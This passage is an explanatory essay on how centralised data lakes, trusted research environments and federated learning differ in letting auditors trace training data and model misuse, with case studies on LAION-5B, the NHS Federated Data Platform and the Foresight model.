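# Centralised and distributed training data: what each lets overseers see of model misuse

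## Three ways to hold training data and what an overseer needs to see

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from training data, such as patient records, bank transactions, photographs or text messages. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit these examples. There are three common ways to hold the data during training. An organisation can copy records from many sources into a central data lake, a single store under its own control. It can admit approved people to a trusted research environment (TRE), a secure computing environment for analysing data that should not leave. Or several data holders can use federated learning, which trains one shared model by combining a contribution from each of them without giving the operator readable access to their records.

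People usually compare these arrangements by how well they protect privacy, but they also differ in what an overseer can find out about model misuse. An overseer is anyone whose job is to check a model or its data, such as a data custodian, an internal or external auditor, a regulator or a court. Model misuse means either training a model on data without permission to use it for that purpose, or using a finished model for a forbidden or harmful purpose.

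Suppose ten hospitals, each with 10,000 patient records, train a model that recommends doses of a drug. One patient has withdrawn consent for the use of her record. At one hospital, somebody has altered 50 records to make the model recommend the wrong dose for certain patients, an attack called data poisoning. Those 50 are 0.5% of that hospital's records and 0.05% of all 100,000. Some months after release, the model recommends a dangerous dose.

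This leaves an overseer with four tasks. The first is to audit the training data by establishing which records went into the model and whether the withdrawn one was among them. That depends on provenance, the record of where data came from, what happened to them and which models used them. The second is to detect the poisoning, ideally before release. The third is to trace the dangerous dose to its source, which may be the 50 altered records, one hospital's odd way of recording body weight, or a bedside typing error unrelated to training. The fourth is to monitor the model's later use, because a clinic may start running it on children when the hospitals approved it only for adults.

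### The central data lake

To build a data lake, each hospital sends the operator a copy of its 10,000 records, normally after removing names and addresses. The operator's staff reconcile the formats (one hospital records weight in kilograms, another in pounds), remove duplicates and store the result. An engineer selects a training set and runs the training program on the operator's machines. The program goes through the records many times, compares the model's dose with the dose in the record, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This produces a single file, the trained model, which the operator can install in its own service or give to the hospitals.

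*Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics* (Malpetti, Scutari and colleagues, 2025) ranks central pooling highest for data exposure, since every contributor has to trust the central custodian. The custodian is legally responsible for compliance and security. *Admission Mechanisms for Scalable Federated Health Data Collaboration* (Fenoglio, Nieroda and colleagues, 2026) describes the advantage of a common administrative environment, where one set of identity and access controls can govern all users and datasets. The hospitals keep their originals, so every record now exists in two versions. A withdrawal of consent at the hospital has no effect in the lake until somebody passes it on.

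### The trusted research environment

For a long time, researchers in England worked on their own copies of data. Denholm (2025) describes how a researcher proposed a project, went through ethics approval and contracts, received a copy of the data, analysed it on a computer at their own organisation, and had a duty to delete it afterwards. The supplier had no control over the analyses and relied on contracts and on pseudonymisation, the removal of direct identifiers such as names. *Better, Broader, Safer* (2022), a review for the British government by Goldacre and Morley, explains that pseudonymisation gives little protection, because someone who knows a woman's approximate age, roughly where she lives and roughly when she had her children can often pick out her record and read the rest of it. Two national programmes to gather and distribute family doctors' records, in 2013 and 2021, met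 strong objections, and by the end of 2021 about three million patients had opted out. The 2021 programme resumed only with a public commitment that detailed national records would be accessible solely inside a trusted research environment (TRE), which the health service now prefers to call a "secure data environment".

Most British TREs follow the Five Safes, a framework that began as a description of the data laboratory at the Office for National Statistics. The Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023) puts them as questions, in substance these:

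- Safe People: do the researchers have proper training, and do they know their part in protecting the data?
- Safe Projects: is the project lawful, a good use of the data and, for health service records, in the public interest?
- Safe Data: how easily could someone identify individuals in the data?
- Safe Settings: what technical controls limit access?
- Safe Outputs: could results that leave the environment still give somebody away?

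To train the dosing model this way, the researchers submit an application stating their purpose, which the custodian approves or refuses. TRE staff load the approved records, without identifiers, into a workspace used only for that project. The researchers log in remotely, write their training code in the workspace and run it on the TRE's machines, so the records and the partly trained model stay in the same place. *A UK Specification for Trusted Research Environments* (Sood, Li and colleagues, 2024) sets out a common standard for TREs, known as SATRE. Under SATRE, operators must stop users from copying data out through the clipboard, block outgoing internet connections by default and give every user a separate account. Logging who opened which dataset, and when, is recommended but not required.

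Every file that researchers want to take out must pass output checking, an inspection at a checkpoint that many operators call an airlock. *Privacy-by-Design Environments for Large-Scale Health Research and Federated Learning from Data* (Zhang and Kamel Boulos, 2022) describes "airlock managers" who review each import and export. In NHS England's environment, the organisation's own employees check the files for results that single someone out. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* (Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues) gives the example of a table showing that one female accountant from Cornwall died of a new Covid variant. A checker can spot this by reading the table, but nobody can check a trained model with several million parameters that way.

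Some TREs give researchers no direct access to the records. OpenSAFELY, the Bennett Institute's platform, covers more than 58 million people in England, whose records stay on the servers of the companies that supply family doctors with record systems. Researchers write their code against dummy data and submit it, the platform runs it on the real records, and the researchers see only aggregated results, which two people check independently before release. The platform also publishes logs of all the code that has run on patients' records, so people without access to the data can look up what researchers did with it.

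### Federated learning

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "federated learning". The researchers worked at Google and were thinking of phones, since people's photographs and typing make good training data but much of it is too private to upload. Their method, federated averaging, runs in rounds. In the ten-hospital example, a central server starts each round by sending the current model to the hospitals, which are called clients. Each hospital trains the model for a while on its own 10,000 records, using its own machines. It then sends back either the changed parameters or, equivalently, their difference from the model it received. This difference is called the client's update. The server averages the results to get the model for the next round. The rounds continue until the model meets a stopping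 rule.

The average gives more weight to clients with more data. If client k holds nₖ of the n records and returns parameters wₖ, the new model is

w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Each of the ten hospitals holds 10,000 of the 100,000 records, so each has a weight of one tenth. If nine hospitals return 0.50 for a parameter and the hospital with the poisoned records returns 0.70, the new value is 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.52. The server receives only each hospital's parameters and record count, not its patient records, and the basic method does not check the counts.

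Averaging the parameters of separately trained models can produce a poor model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate samples of 600 images. The average of the two performed badly when they had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it fitted the full training set much better than either model did alone. Federated averaging therefore gives every participant the same model at the start of each round. When the participants are phones, the server picks a random fraction of them for each round, perhaps ten thousand out of ten million, whereas a consortium of hospitals or banks is small and all its members take part every time.

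Updates can reveal a lot about the data behind them. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) note that in common models for predicting the next word, some parameters change only if the user typed a particular word, so anyone who reads the update can list the words. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If hospital A's update is 4, hospital B's is 7, the mask is 30 and every result keeps only its last two digits, then A sends 34 and B sends 77. Neither number alone reveals the update behind it, but they add up to 111, which leaves 11, the sum of 4 and 7. In practice there is a mask for every parameter and every pair of clients. If a client drops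 out, its masks no longer cancel, so clients give one another encrypted pieces of their secrets beforehand, and enough of the remaining clients can rebuild what is missing. Each client also adds a private mask, which protects its update if the server wrongly reports it as missing. The protocol still works if up to a third of the users fail to finish. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), it also stays secure against an attacker who controls up to a third of the devices and can watch everything on the server. The same protection prevents an honest overseer at the server from reading any of the ten hospitals' individual updates, including the one from the hospital with the 50 bad records.

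A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the processor walls off so that the machine's own operator should be unable to read or alter its contents. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), who use TEEs on AMD and Intel processors in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, say the properties that matter are that data in memory stay confidential and the program runs unaltered. A server inside a TEE can therefore combine hospitals' updates, or even their raw records, without the company that owns the server seeing either. Current TEEs have known weaknesses, however, so this protection is not guaranteed.

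A hospital that sends data to a TEE still wants to know what is running there, and secure aggregation does not help with that. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) lists both TEEs and the family of methods that includes secure aggregation as ways to control how a computation runs, but of the two it lists only TEEs as a way to verify it. TEEs allow this through remote attestation, a signed statement from a TEE that lets outsiders check which program it is running. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the terms for the Internet Engineering Task Force. The machine being examined, the attester, produces evidence, typically digitally signed measurements of its software. A verifier compares the evidence with reference values. A relying party, such as a hospital about to send records, uses the verifier's result to decide whether to go ahead. Attestation can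 establish that a machine is running a certain program, but somebody still has to read the program to learn whether it does anything objectionable. Attestation also does not check the data, so an attested program will train on 50 false records just as it would on true ones.

### Location, control and use

"Centralised" and "distributed" can describe three separate things: where the data are held, who controls the computation, and where the finished model runs.

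Early federated learning kept both the data and control over them with the client. The definition that researchers settled on in 2019 required each client's raw data to be stored locally and not exchanged or transferred. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) proposed a definition that leaves out location and instead requires clients to keep full control over their data, over which programs may use them and over how well those programs anonymise the results. Google has since rebuilt its system along these lines, so that encrypted raw data leave the phone but only programs already on a public list can process them. In OpenSAFELY, by contrast, the records stay where they are and outsiders write the code. Names are a poor guide to these arrangements, since "federated" in a title such as the NHS Federated Data Platform need not mean federated learning.

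Where the model runs, and for whom, is also a separate decision. Fenoglio and colleagues built a demonstration in which hospitals A and B train a model together, and hospital C may contribute updates but may not use the resulting model. They simulated the hospitals' data with portions of a public collection of bowel-tissue images. With C's contribution, the model's average recall on cancer-related tissue (the share of such images that it identifies correctly) rose from 50.2% to 67.4%. The system still refused C's request to run the model.

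The ten hospitals could easily end up with a mixture. They might keep their records on their own servers and run whatever code a software company sends them, while the company writes the training program, sets the number of rounds and decides who takes part. The finished dosing model might then sit in the company's cloud, where doctors send a patient's details and get a dose back. That project has distributed data, largely central control of the training and an entirely central model, and the company has the log of the dangerous dose. Or the hospitals could pool their records in a lake and each install a copy of the model on their own computers. The lake's operator would then have every training record but may never hear about the dose.

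### Two opposed arguments about misuse

One argument is that pooling data makes misuse visible, because an overseer can see everything if all the records, and all the work anyone does on them, are in one place. Goldacre and Morley apply this argument to family doctors in England, where each practice decides separately which exports of its records to allow. They found a "large, poorly documented, and poorly understood network" of data flows. Practices had often approved some flows for research and not others, and nobody could say whether this was deliberate or whether some applicants had just been more persistent. Goldacre and Morley expected a single national system to improve oversight by replacing these flows.

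The argument that misuse in a pooled system will be found and stopped needs two premises beyond the overseer's access to all 100,000 records. The overseer must be able to tell which records are wrong, for example that this patient withdrew her consent last spring or that those 50 doses are false. The overseer must also be able to act on the problem, such as by deleting the record, halting the training or recalling the model. Goldacre and Morley want all access to data to happen on platforms where misuse is "obstructed, and easily detected". They mean pooled data inside a TRE, with its logs and its checkpoint, and they oppose handing out copies from a central store.

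The rival argument is that distribution limits misuse in the first place, because no one holds all the data. A thief, a dishonest employee or an overreaching operator who gets into one hospital's system reaches 10,000 records rather than 100,000. Goldacre and Morley support a national system, but they note that the risk of re-identifying people grows as a dataset covers more of the population, and that each additional user slightly raises the chance that one is untrustworthy. Federated learning sends out model updates instead of records, and McMahan and colleagues point out that an update can never contain more information than the records behind it and will generally contain much less.

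The remaining premise is that each owner can refuse. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* (Casaletto, Bernier and colleagues, 2023) describes networks in which data providers keep full control of the data inside their own computing environment and outside collaborators send in code. Malpetti and colleagues conclude that federated learning limits the risk of misuse because every party retains complete control over its data. On this view, the hospital that received the patient's withdrawal can leave her record out of the next round without asking a central operator. A hospital that objects to a new purpose, such as setting insurance premiums, can decline to train for it. Anyone who wants all 100,000 records for that purpose has to persuade all ten owners.

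## Auditing training data held in one place

To audit the training data for the ten hospitals' dosing model, an overseer has to establish which records were used, whether anyone had permission to use them for this purpose, and whether the documentation of both is accurate. If all 100,000 records are in one data lake and the operator kept good logs, identifying the ones used may take an afternoon. Where the data are stored matters much less for the other two questions.

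### Establishing which records went in

A data lake keeps changing as hospitals add patients and correct mistakes, so a careful operator freezes a copy of the chosen records, called a dataset version, before training a model. Suppose version 7 dates from 1 March and holds all 100,000 records. Later corrections go into version 8 and leave version 7 unchanged.

The operator also computes a cryptographic hash, a short number that serves as a fingerprint of the frozen copy. SHA-256, a common method, produces a number usually written as 64 characters, whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of one patient's weight gives a completely different one. The method is designed to make it infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash.

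A lineage log connects these fingerprints by listing, for every step, the input files, the program that ran, the output files, the time and the user. One entry might record that training run 31 started on 20 March, read version 7 and produced a certain model file, with a hash for each. The operator should also store the whole training pipeline, meaning the code, its settings, the software versions and the starting number for any random choices. The auditor needs these because a training program may not use every record it reads. It might drop patients under 18, or set aside a random tenth of the records to test the finished model.

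Suppose the patient withdrew her consent on 12 March. The auditor hashes the model file that the clinic is using, finds the matching log entry and learns that run 31 produced the model from version 7. The auditor then hashes the stored copy of version 7 to check that it is unchanged. The patient's hospital supplies the code that stands for her in the lake, and the auditor uses it to find her record in version 7. Rerunning the selection step shows whether the program trained on her record or kept it for testing. If it trained on the record, it did so eight days after she withdrew. Had the run finished on 10 March, her consent would still have covered it, because under European and British data protection law withdrawing consent does not make earlier use unlawful.

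Her hospital may want proof without seeing other people's records. The operator can provide this by building a hash tree. It hashes each record separately, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until a single hash remains, which it publishes. To prove that a record is among the 100,000, the operator hands over the 17 neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the path from that record to the top (17 because 2¹⁷ is 131,072, the first power of two above 100,000). If the records are sorted by patient code, the operator can also prove that a code is absent by showing that the codes on either side of it are adjacent in the tree. This second proof requires somebody to have checked that the list is sorted.

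The most thorough check is to train the model again from the stored pipeline and compare the results. Even if the operator has been honest, the two models may not match exactly, because computers round off their sums. In standard arithmetic on most machines, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Processors that work in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the new model slightly, and even a slight change produces a completely different hash. Operators can often force a fixed order, though this slows training. Otherwise the auditor has to decide how large a difference to accept.

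### When the operator writes the log

The operator could train the model on version 7 plus 5,000 records from an eleventh hospital that had refused permission, and log only version 7. The stored copy of version 7 would still match its hash, and the model file would match too, because the operator hashed the model it actually made. Matching hashes prove that these are the files named in the log, but not that the training program read only that dataset.

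Operators can make a log harder to alter by including in each entry the hash of the previous one. Changing an entry from March then breaks every later link. An operator who controls the whole log could recompute the links, so someone else should hold a copy of the latest hash. For example, each of the ten hospitals could save a copy every evening. These copies stop the operator from rewriting old entries, but not from writing a false entry on the day or leaving out a run.

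To catch that, the auditor needs evidence that the operator did not produce. Each hospital has its own list of the files it sent. If the operator rents its computers, the cloud company has billing records, and a bill for 200 hours of processing is hard to reconcile with a log of one 20-hour run. A full rerun would probably expose the extra 5,000 records too. Further evidence can come from cryptographic proofs of training and from membership inference, a statistical test for whether a model was trained on a given record.

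The operator's log also does not record what happens to a copy of the data after it leaves. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, audits organisations that receive its data against the agreements they signed. One recipient is Our Future Health, a research programme that may pass data on to others under sub-licences. In a follow-up review in summer 2025, NHS England (2025) checked on earlier findings through a desk-based assessment and video calls, using an action plan and evidence that Our Future Health supplied. One finding was still open at the end of the review. An audit done this way relies heavily on what the recipient chooses to show.

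### Open and closed collections

People with no connection to the operator can search an open collection for problems themselves. In 2022 the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a public index of about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with their captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. That September an artist who goes by the name Lapine searched the index through a public website, without needing permission or a reply from LAION, and found photographs of her face that her doctor had taken in 2013 for her medical file.

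In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding images of child sexual abuse through LAION's index. He used LAION's scores for unsafe content to narrow the search, then checked the remaining links with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares images with known abuse material. PhotoDNA uses perceptual hashes, which stay similar when somebody resizes or slightly edits a picture, whereas a cryptographic hash would change completely. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because the tool recognises only known images and many of the links no longer worked.

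LAION took the index offline. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations. Cleaning the index did not change models that developers had already trained. Thiel had recommended withdrawing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards, but the company Runway did not remove its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from a popular download site until August 2024, when many people already had their own copies. Outsiders found what LAION had missed, but it took them well over a year.

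When a collection is closed, outsiders have to rely on the operator's description of it. The large AI companies mostly keep their training sets closed. In October 2026, ten of them, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made commitments to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator. SC Media UK's *UK privacy watchdog secures AI company commitments on data protection* lists more transparency, stronger ways for people to exercise their rights, and more rigorous assessment of safeguards, none of which lets an outsider search the data.

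Hospitals cannot publish patients' records the way LAION published its links. They can publish hashes of their dataset versions, lists of approved projects and, as OpenSAFELY does, the code that was run on the data. None of this lets outsiders check whether the dose recorded for a particular patient is correct.

### Who could see the data in the NHS Federated Data Platform

The NHS Federated Data Platform is a system for running health services in England, built on software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company. One part of it, the National Data Integration Tenant, takes in data from other organisations, including data that identify patients, and removes the identities before passing the data on. NHS England's *Response to the National Data Guardian’s request for clarification* describes the controls on this part. Access is time-limited and tied to a role and a purpose. Administrator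 accounts for external users need senior approval and a new check every three months. Every month, an NHS England team inspects the logs of what each user did.

In the same response, NHS England admitted an error in its data protection impact assessment, the document in which an organisation sets out who will use personal data and what could go wrong. It had written that only its own staff could see directly identifiable data in this part of the platform. In fact, three Palantir engineers had administrator-level access, and as of 15 June 2026 another 33 engineers from various suppliers had narrower access for particular tasks. NHS England apologised, corrected the document and began looking for ways to reduce suppliers' access. It said that engineers do not routinely open patient data and may not use it for their own purposes.

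An oversight group discussed the mistake on 15 May. According to NHS England's *Data Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026), members later had the minutes changed to make clear that their main concern had been the error itself, not the press coverage. On 28 May, before the minutes were changed, a health minister, Gill (2026), told Parliament in *NHS: Databases* that NHS England had maintained its assessments to reflect how the platform was designed and operated. Digital Health's *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* reports that Gill later apologised for the error, but argued that it "didn't change who has access to the data" and that audits could show who had used what.

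Gill may well be right that the logs were accurate throughout. Monthly inspections can catch an engineer who opens records without a reason, but inspectors would also have to compare the list of accounts with the published assessment to find that NHS England has told the public no engineers have access. It took the National Data Guardian, the official adviser on the confidentiality of health data, to get the discrepancy explained. Even then, the Guardian could not verify that the engineers needed their access, according to *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data* (Stan, 2026).

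This case contains no evidence that a supplier misused records or trained a model on them. It still matters for model audits because the organisation that ran the platform also wrote the assessment and inspected the logs. Administrators can sometimes change what a system records, and NHS England did not say in its response whether the three Palantir engineers could do so. An auditor would want the logs stored where those engineers could not access them.

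### Foresight

Foresight is a generative AI model that predicts the next event in a medical history from the ones before it, roughly as a chatbot's model predicts text. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified records in NHS England's secure data environment, TRE. Amazon Web Services and Databricks provided the computing but had no access to the data or the model. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* puts the training data at more than 10 billion events, such as diagnoses and vaccinations, from about 57 million people between November 2018 and December 2023. The research team's slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), give a figure of about 8 billion events. The two figures may come from different stages of preparation, and a published count and hash for each dataset version would have explained the difference.

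King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (7 May 2025) announced the project and discussed predicting heart attacks, hospital admissions and new diagnoses across the whole population. According to the announcement, the data were available for Covid-19 research, the model was restricted to such research for the time being, and the team was exploring how to widen its scope.

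The permission came from an umbrella agreement made during the pandemic, under which NHS Digital, which later became part of NHS England, shared data with a group of universities for research on Covid-19 and heart disease. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a national research institute, led the programme through its British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre. In a written answer to Parliament, *Medical Records*, health minister Merron (2025) said that an independent group advising on data releases examined the agreement repeatedly between 2020 and 2022, and that a professional advisory group representing family doctors (GPs) gave advice on it in June 2020 and July 2021. The independent group and its successor did not review the individual projects. The programme's own oversight board approved those and sent the NHS a list every quarter, on which Foresight was project CCU078. According to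 Merron (2025) in *NHS: Databases*, an NHS representative sat on the board and had to agree to each project. NHS England therefore had a say in approving Foresight and a record of its existence.

A joint committee of the British Medical Association (the doctors' union) and the Royal College of General Practitioners said it had not known that GP data collected for Covid-19 research were part of the training set for an AI model. This mattered to the two organisations because GPs are legally responsible for the records they hold. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that David Wrigley of the British Medical Association said it was unclear whether NHS England had followed the correct processes. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). The committee asked NHS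 England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the ICO. NHS England paused the project on 29 May.

NHS England defended the project's safeguards in Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). A spokesperson said that the GPs' advisory group had reviewed the data sharing agreement, and that only approved researchers could work in the secure environment, where staff checked all results before release. The spokesperson added that NHS England's data protection officer would review the matter. Even if all of this is true, it does not answer the GPs' complaint. They had not alleged a leak, and their representatives had reviewed an agreement in 2020 and 2021, whereas Foresight began in 2023, according to medConfidential, which campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records.

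medConfidential complained to the ICO in July 2025. In medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), the group argued that a dataset collected solely for Covid-19 purposes could not lawfully train a general predictive model. It also pointed out that NHS England's public register had an entry for the umbrella agreement but no details of Foresight, and that it could find no minutes of an independent review of the project. By then NHS England had ended the arrangement that let the board approve projects and had started sending them to its current independent advisers, the Advisory Group for Data.

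That group's first review of the programme's other projects is good evidence of how hard the permission was to apply. On 12 June 2025 it considered eight projects whose researchers all wanted to use the same Covid-only GP data. NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025) records that the group supported four and that a majority of members opposed the other four as they stood. (medConfidential wrongly states in its complaint that the group declined to support most of them.) For example, a study of stroke and dementia fell within the Covid-19 purpose, but a study of hospital use in the last year of life was too broad. Members disagreed on three of the projects, although they had all read the same papers. The group found the paperwork for all eight unclear about which datasets the researchers would use.

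The group also asked whether any of the projects involved AI, and advised that applications should disclose any plan to build a model. It wanted those responsible for the data to know how people would use a model's outputs after a project ended. It also warned that the training data would not be readily available once the programme closed, which could prevent anyone from repeating the work. An auditor who wanted to retrain a model from its stored pipeline would have the same problem.

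The purpose of a project can determine whose records belong in it. Patients in England can opt out of having their confidential records used for research and planning. According to medConfidential, NHS England did not apply this opt-out to the pandemic data, which was legitimate because pandemic work was exempt. If Foresight was not Covid-19 research, NHS England would have had to decide again whether to leave those patients out. Overseers could therefore easily find a patient's record by searching the dataset, but they could not tell from the search whether it should have been there.

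Neither NHS England nor the ICO appears to have published the conclusions of its inquiries. An NHS England official gave the Advisory Group for Data an oral update in August 2025, in a session listed as confidential (NHS England, 2025). The following month, the ICO released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight to someone who had requested it (ICO, *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025).

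The fullest account of the outcome is medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, a 2026 article that is hostile to HDR UK. It reports the ICO's finding that NHS England was the data controller, the body legally responsible for deciding how the data are used, and that HDR UK was not. It also reports that the ICO accepted Foresight as a Covid-19 project because NHS England had accepted HDR UK's assurances that it was one. But the article also refers to ICO findings that the team had not followed NHS England's rules. Both could be true, since a project can have a permitted purpose and still skip a required step, but outsiders cannot check without the ICO's report. There is no public ruling on whether the training was lawful. The project was still on hold when the article appeared.

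In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint, a paper not yet peer reviewed. In the passage that medConfidential quotes, they write that they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training set, and had not yet asked to take any results out of the environment. medConfidential also noticed that the preprint's list of datasets omits a special pandemic dataset on ethnicity, although the researchers stress how well their data represent the population. The group says that all the programme's projects had access to all its data, and that outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the researchers used the ethnicity data. NHS England could probably find out from the environment's logs, if they record which tables each project read.

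The secure environment did help once somebody objected. Both the model and the data were inside it, so NHS England could stop the work with one decision and keep everything for inspection. Even medConfidential accepted that the model was in a locked folder under NHS England's control. If NHS England had sent copies of the data to the universities, it would have had to ask each of them to stop and trust their replies.

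But none of these controls could establish whether Foresight counted as Covid-19 research, because that depended on how people read a few words in an agreement that predated the project. A lineage log can record that a run used the pandemic GP data under approval CCU078, but an overseer still has to read the approval, compare it with the model's purpose, and check whether the people who gave it had the authority to do so. Foresight also came to light because its makers announced it. The oversight board of OpenSAFELY (2025), worried that the public would confuse the two projects, cited its own public code and GPs' control over their data as safeguards. On OpenSAFELY, a GP could have looked up the training code before any press release.

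Permissions also change. According to medConfidential, a new legal direction in 2026 allowed uses of the pandemic GP data beyond Covid-19. An auditor has to judge each training run by the rules in force when it took place, so the operator should store dated versions of its permissions with its datasets.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act covers both the contents of training data and permission to use them, but much of it does not apply yet. For AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that score people's creditworthiness, Article 10 will require developers to manage their training data properly. This includes addressing where the data came from, how they were prepared and, for personal data, why they were originally collected, which is the point at issue in Foresight. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors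 and complete. Developers must describe the data's provenance in technical documentation and keep that documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Market authorities can also demand access to the training data.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. Amendments adopted that year moved them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. If Foresight had been in the EU, this exemption might have covered it at the stage it had reached.

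Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to automatically log events while they are running, such as the dosing model's recommendation to a particular clinic. These logs would help an overseer trace the dangerous dose but would not show whether the withdrawn patient's record was used to train the model. To check that, the overseer would need the technical documentation and the data.

Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, already have to publish a summary of their training content. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duty began. In the Commission's template, they name the large public datasets they used and list the web domains that supplied the most content, generally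 the top tenth. A reader could learn that a developer used LAION-5B, but not whether a particular photograph was in the training set.

Under the European Health Data Space regulation, access to health data will work much as it does in a British TRE. Most of the regulation's rules on research use will apply from 26 March 2029. Anyone training a model on individual patients' records will need a permit from a public body and will have to work in a secure processing environment. The permit will specify the data and the purpose. Users will be able to see only the data it covers and take out only results that contain no personal data. Patients will have a right to opt out, but opting out will not affect permits already issued, so their records could lawfully stay in projects already under way.

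The environment's operator must log who accessed the data and what they did, and keep the logs for at least a year, or longer if they are needed for an audit. The AI Act requires technical documentation to be kept for ten years. An overseer investigating a dangerous dose five years after release could therefore have the developer's description of the training data but no access logs to check it against, unless the operator had chosen to keep them.

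## Auditing training data that stay with their owners

If the ten hospitals train their dosing model by federated learning, an overseer has no single store to search for the withdrawn patient's record. Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI*, argue that federated medical models are opaque in two ways. Inference opacity means that nobody can follow how a deep-learning model gets from a patient's details to its output. Federation opacity means that the people responsible for the model cannot access, analyse or curate the data it was trained on. When nobody can explain why a model recommended a dangerous dose, a developer with a data lake can still search the records for a cause, but a federated developer cannot.

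Hatherley and colleagues argue that this causes several problems. Developers cannot look for poisoned records or see whether the combined patients come mostly from one group. They also cannot correct differences between sites, such as when a first-year trainee labels the scans at one hospital while several experienced people agree on each label at another. When the model makes mistakes, developers struggle to identify which hospital supplied the bad data, so nobody can hold that hospital responsible. Hospitals may also overlook consent. In an invented case, a patient with a history of body dysmorphia discovers that his records are helping to train a model that scores people's attractiveness before and after nose surgery. The hospital tells him that it does not need his consent because it has not shared his data with anyone.

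A peer-reviewed version, *Federation Opacity and the Promise of Federated Learning in Healthcare*, appeared in the American Journal of Bioethics in March 2026. Bak, Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues replied in *Does Swarm Learning Solve Federation Opacity?* (2026) that federation opacity is a key problem and that decentralisation also needs governance. Swarm learning, a variant of federated learning without a fixed central server, changes who combines the updates, but the records are still visible only to the hospitals that hold them.

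Inference opacity affects a model trained in a data lake just as much, so the argument depends on federation opacity. The developers and the server cannot see the training records, but each hospital can read its own 10,000, and between them the hospitals can read all 100,000. However, no single party can see all the records together, and nobody else can check what a hospital says about its share. Closed data lakes also have the second problem, because outsiders depend on the operator's word. The Spanish data protection agency, AEPD, and the European Data Protection Supervisor treat the problem as one that projects have to solve. In a joint report of June 2025, they wrote that federated learning must include specific measures to assure the quality of distributed training data.

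### Visiting some of the sites

The simplest measure is to send an auditor to the hospitals. Suppose that 20 hospitals take part, one of them breaks the rules, and the auditor visits five at random in each round. The auditor has a 25% chance of visiting the offender in any one round. The chance of visiting it at least once is 44% after two rounds, 68% after four, and about 90% after eight (1 − 0.75⁸).

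An auditor who never repeated a visit would reach all 20 hospitals in four rounds, but each hospital would know after its visit that no auditor would return.

These are only the odds of visiting the right hospital. If a visit uncovers the problem half the time, the chance of success drops to 12.5% per round and about 66% over eight rounds. The 66% figure also assumes that visits are independent, but an auditor who missed forged consent forms in spring may well miss them again in autumn. Visits are also slow. A round of training can take minutes, but a round of audits might take three months. Eight rounds would then take two years, and doctors may have been using the model for most of that time.

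A visit lets an auditor compare the records with evidence from outside the dataset. She can check the recorded doses against what the pharmacy dispensed, look up the patient's withdrawal in the consent register, and ask the staff how they measure body weight. These checks might show her that 50 doses are false. Calculations on the stored numbers alone cannot establish what a nurse gave a patient.

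Establishing that these records produced the hospital's update is harder. A dishonest hospital could show the auditor a clean dataset and train on a different one. To let the auditor check for this, the hospital would have to freeze its dataset before training and give someone else a hash of it. The auditor could then rerun one round of training on the frozen data and compare the result with the update the hospital sent, allowing for small rounding differences. If the project uses secure aggregation, the server never sees the hospital's update separately, so the hospital would also have to provide a hash of the update.

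Some faults also cannot be found by checking one hospital at a time. Two hospitals may hold records of the same patient, who is then counted twice, or one hospital may consistently record weight in kilograms and another in pounds. When the data are held on millions of phones, an auditor cannot visit them all.

### Proving a calculation without showing the data

A hospital can prove some things about its data without showing the data to anyone. It starts by publishing a commitment, a short code computed from the data and a secret random number. The code reveals nothing about the data, and the hospital cannot later find different data to fit it. A plain hash would also bind the hospital to its data, but without the random number, somebody could guess the contents of a record, hash the guess and see whether it matched.

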